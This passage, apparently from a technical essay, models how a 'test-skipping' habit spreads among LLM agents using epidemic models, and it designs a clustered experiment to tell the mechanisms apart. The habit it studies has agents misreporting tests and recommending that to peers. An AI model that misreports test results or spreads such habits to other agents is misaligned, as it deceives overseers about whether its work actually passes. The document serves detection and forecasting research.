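At a recovery rate of 0.2 a day, the test-skipping habit dies out when x is below one-sixth and can grow when x is higher. If x rises as the habit becomes common, carriers appear to become more persuasive as their number grows, even though each message still works independently. The same pattern would appear if agents needed to hear from several carriers before adopting the habit.

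Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues showed that, in populations that mix at random, a single contagion whose transmission rate β(I) changes with the number of carriers can exactly reproduce almost any curve that two interacting contagions produce. So even perfect counts of the agents carrying one habit can't distinguish the two explanations. Knowing the network didn't solve the problem in their simulations. The number of infected neighbours an agent had when it became infected distinguished both mechanisms from a simple contagion, but not from each other.

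The operator needs to know which mechanism is causing the spread, because removing the second habit would help only if the contagions interact. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues suggest using β(I) as a practical summary when the mechanism is unknown. They consider it virtually impossible to measure social reinforcement in real social systems, where countless ideas interact. An experiment with agents can avoid much of this difficulty by starting every agent with a clean context and logging any other habits that appear.

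### Small errors near the threshold

A forecast can also fail even when the model is right, because the final size is very sensitive to R0 near the threshold. An R0 of 1.1 gives a final size of 17.6% and an R0 of 1.3 gives 42.3%, so for 10,000 agents, an error of 0.2 in R0 changes the forecast from about 1,760 carriers to 4,230. At R0 = 2, the same error changes the final size only from 79.7% to 84.4%.

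Differentiating the final-size relation gives the sensitivity at any R0:

dz/dR0 = z(1 − z) / (1 − R0(1 − z)).

The denominator is close to zero near the threshold, which is why small errors matter so much there.

| R0 | Final size | Extra carriers among 10,000 agents if R0 is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.6% | about 155 |
| 1.3 | 42.3% | about 98 |
| 2 | 79.7% | about 27 |
| 3 | 94.0% | about 7 |

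R0 is easy to misestimate when it is unclear how long carriers keep the habit. When the number of carriers grows by 2% a day, R0 is 1.1 if they keep the habit for five days on average and 1.3 if they keep it for fifteen.

Counting how many agents each carrier converts avoids this problem, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates reproduction numbers from logged transmissions this way. But the counts vary widely between carriers. In the SIR model their variance is R0 + R0², so estimating an R0 of about 1.2 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, requires the complete histories of about 1,000 early carriers. At R0 = 1.1, the whole outbreak involves only 1,760 carriers, so the estimate would come too late to be much use as a forecast.

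### A test that could separate the models

The company in the worked example could compare the models before deployment by splitting its 10,000 agents into 100 isolated clusters of 100. All the agents would have the same weights, prompt and type of task, and the software would choose at random who messages whom within a cluster. The habit would start with no agents in 20 clusters, one agent in 40 clusters and five agents in 20 clusters. It would also start with one agent in each of the remaining 20 clusters, but the software would halve the number of messages there.

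The clusters without carriers measure how often the behaviour starts spontaneously and the effect of shared weights and prompts. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a similar design, in which some agents choose items independently and others see how often earlier agents recommended each item. Repeating the second condition with the same model and items shows how much the outcome varies when agents can influence one another.

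The software logs every message and file an agent reads, with the time and the sender. It also withholds one message in five at random, regardless of content. For each agent, the company finds the first message sent to it that recommends the habit, whether delivered or withheld, and checks whether the agent adopts the habit before reading another such message. Because chance decides which messages arrive, any systematic difference between agents that received the message and agents that didn't is an effect of the message. In the worked example, about 20% of the agents that received it would adopt the habit, and almost none of the others would. With 800 delivered messages, the margin of error on the 20% is about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.3 on an R0 of 2.

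An agent counts as a carrier only once it has misreported a test and recommended the habit to another agent. Tencent's benchmark leaves out the recommendation step. The company estimates the adoption probability separately for each hop in the chain, first for agents that learned the habit from a planted carrier, then for agents that learned it from one of that carrier's recruits, and so on. If the probability falls from 20% to 10% over three hops, a model with a constant adoption probability q is wrong, even if it fits the total.

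To test the model's assumptions about recovery, the log records when each carrier stops showing the behaviour and whether it starts again after another exposure. A session that ends on schedule counts as a censored observation, not as a recovery. If recovery is permanent and happens at a constant rate, about 37% of carriers will show the behaviour for longer than the average duration, and none will relapse.

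*One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025) defines social reinforcement as the effect of repeated exposures beyond what a null model of equivalent exposures predicts. One test for reinforcement sends some agents two messages from one colleague and others one message from each of two colleagues. If the second group adopts the behaviour more often, the number of sources matters even when the number of messages is the same.

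The company would then fit the rival models to some clusters and use them to predict the rest. Withholding a fifth of the messages reduces R0 from 2 to 1.6, which gives these predictions:

| Model | One carrier at the start | Five carriers at the start | One carrier, half the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 3 in 8 clusters have a large outbreak, reaching about 64 agents | 9 in 10 do | Dies out |
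| SIS | 3 in 8 clusters settle at about 38 carriers | 9 in 10 do | Dies out |
| Two sources needed | No spread | Spreads if enough agents hear from two carriers | No spread |
| Common cause only | As many new cases as in clusters without carriers | The same | The same |

The company could measure the adoption curve directly for the model in which agents need several sources. Baumann and Starnini point out that researchers can put the same situation to an agent as often as they like, which is rarely possible with people. Banerjee and Moghaddas found S-shaped curves this way, and the company could compare how well such a curve and a constant q fit the same clusters.

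Each model's score should be the probability it gave to the result in each held-out cluster. Distance from an average curve would be misleading, because with one carrier most clusters have only a few cases and the rest have dozens. A stricter test would leave all 20 half-message clusters out of the fitting. To predict them, a model has to get the effect of contact right, and a curve can fit the other clusters without doing so. The company would need to repeat at least the one-carrier clusters whenever it changed the weights or the standard prompt.
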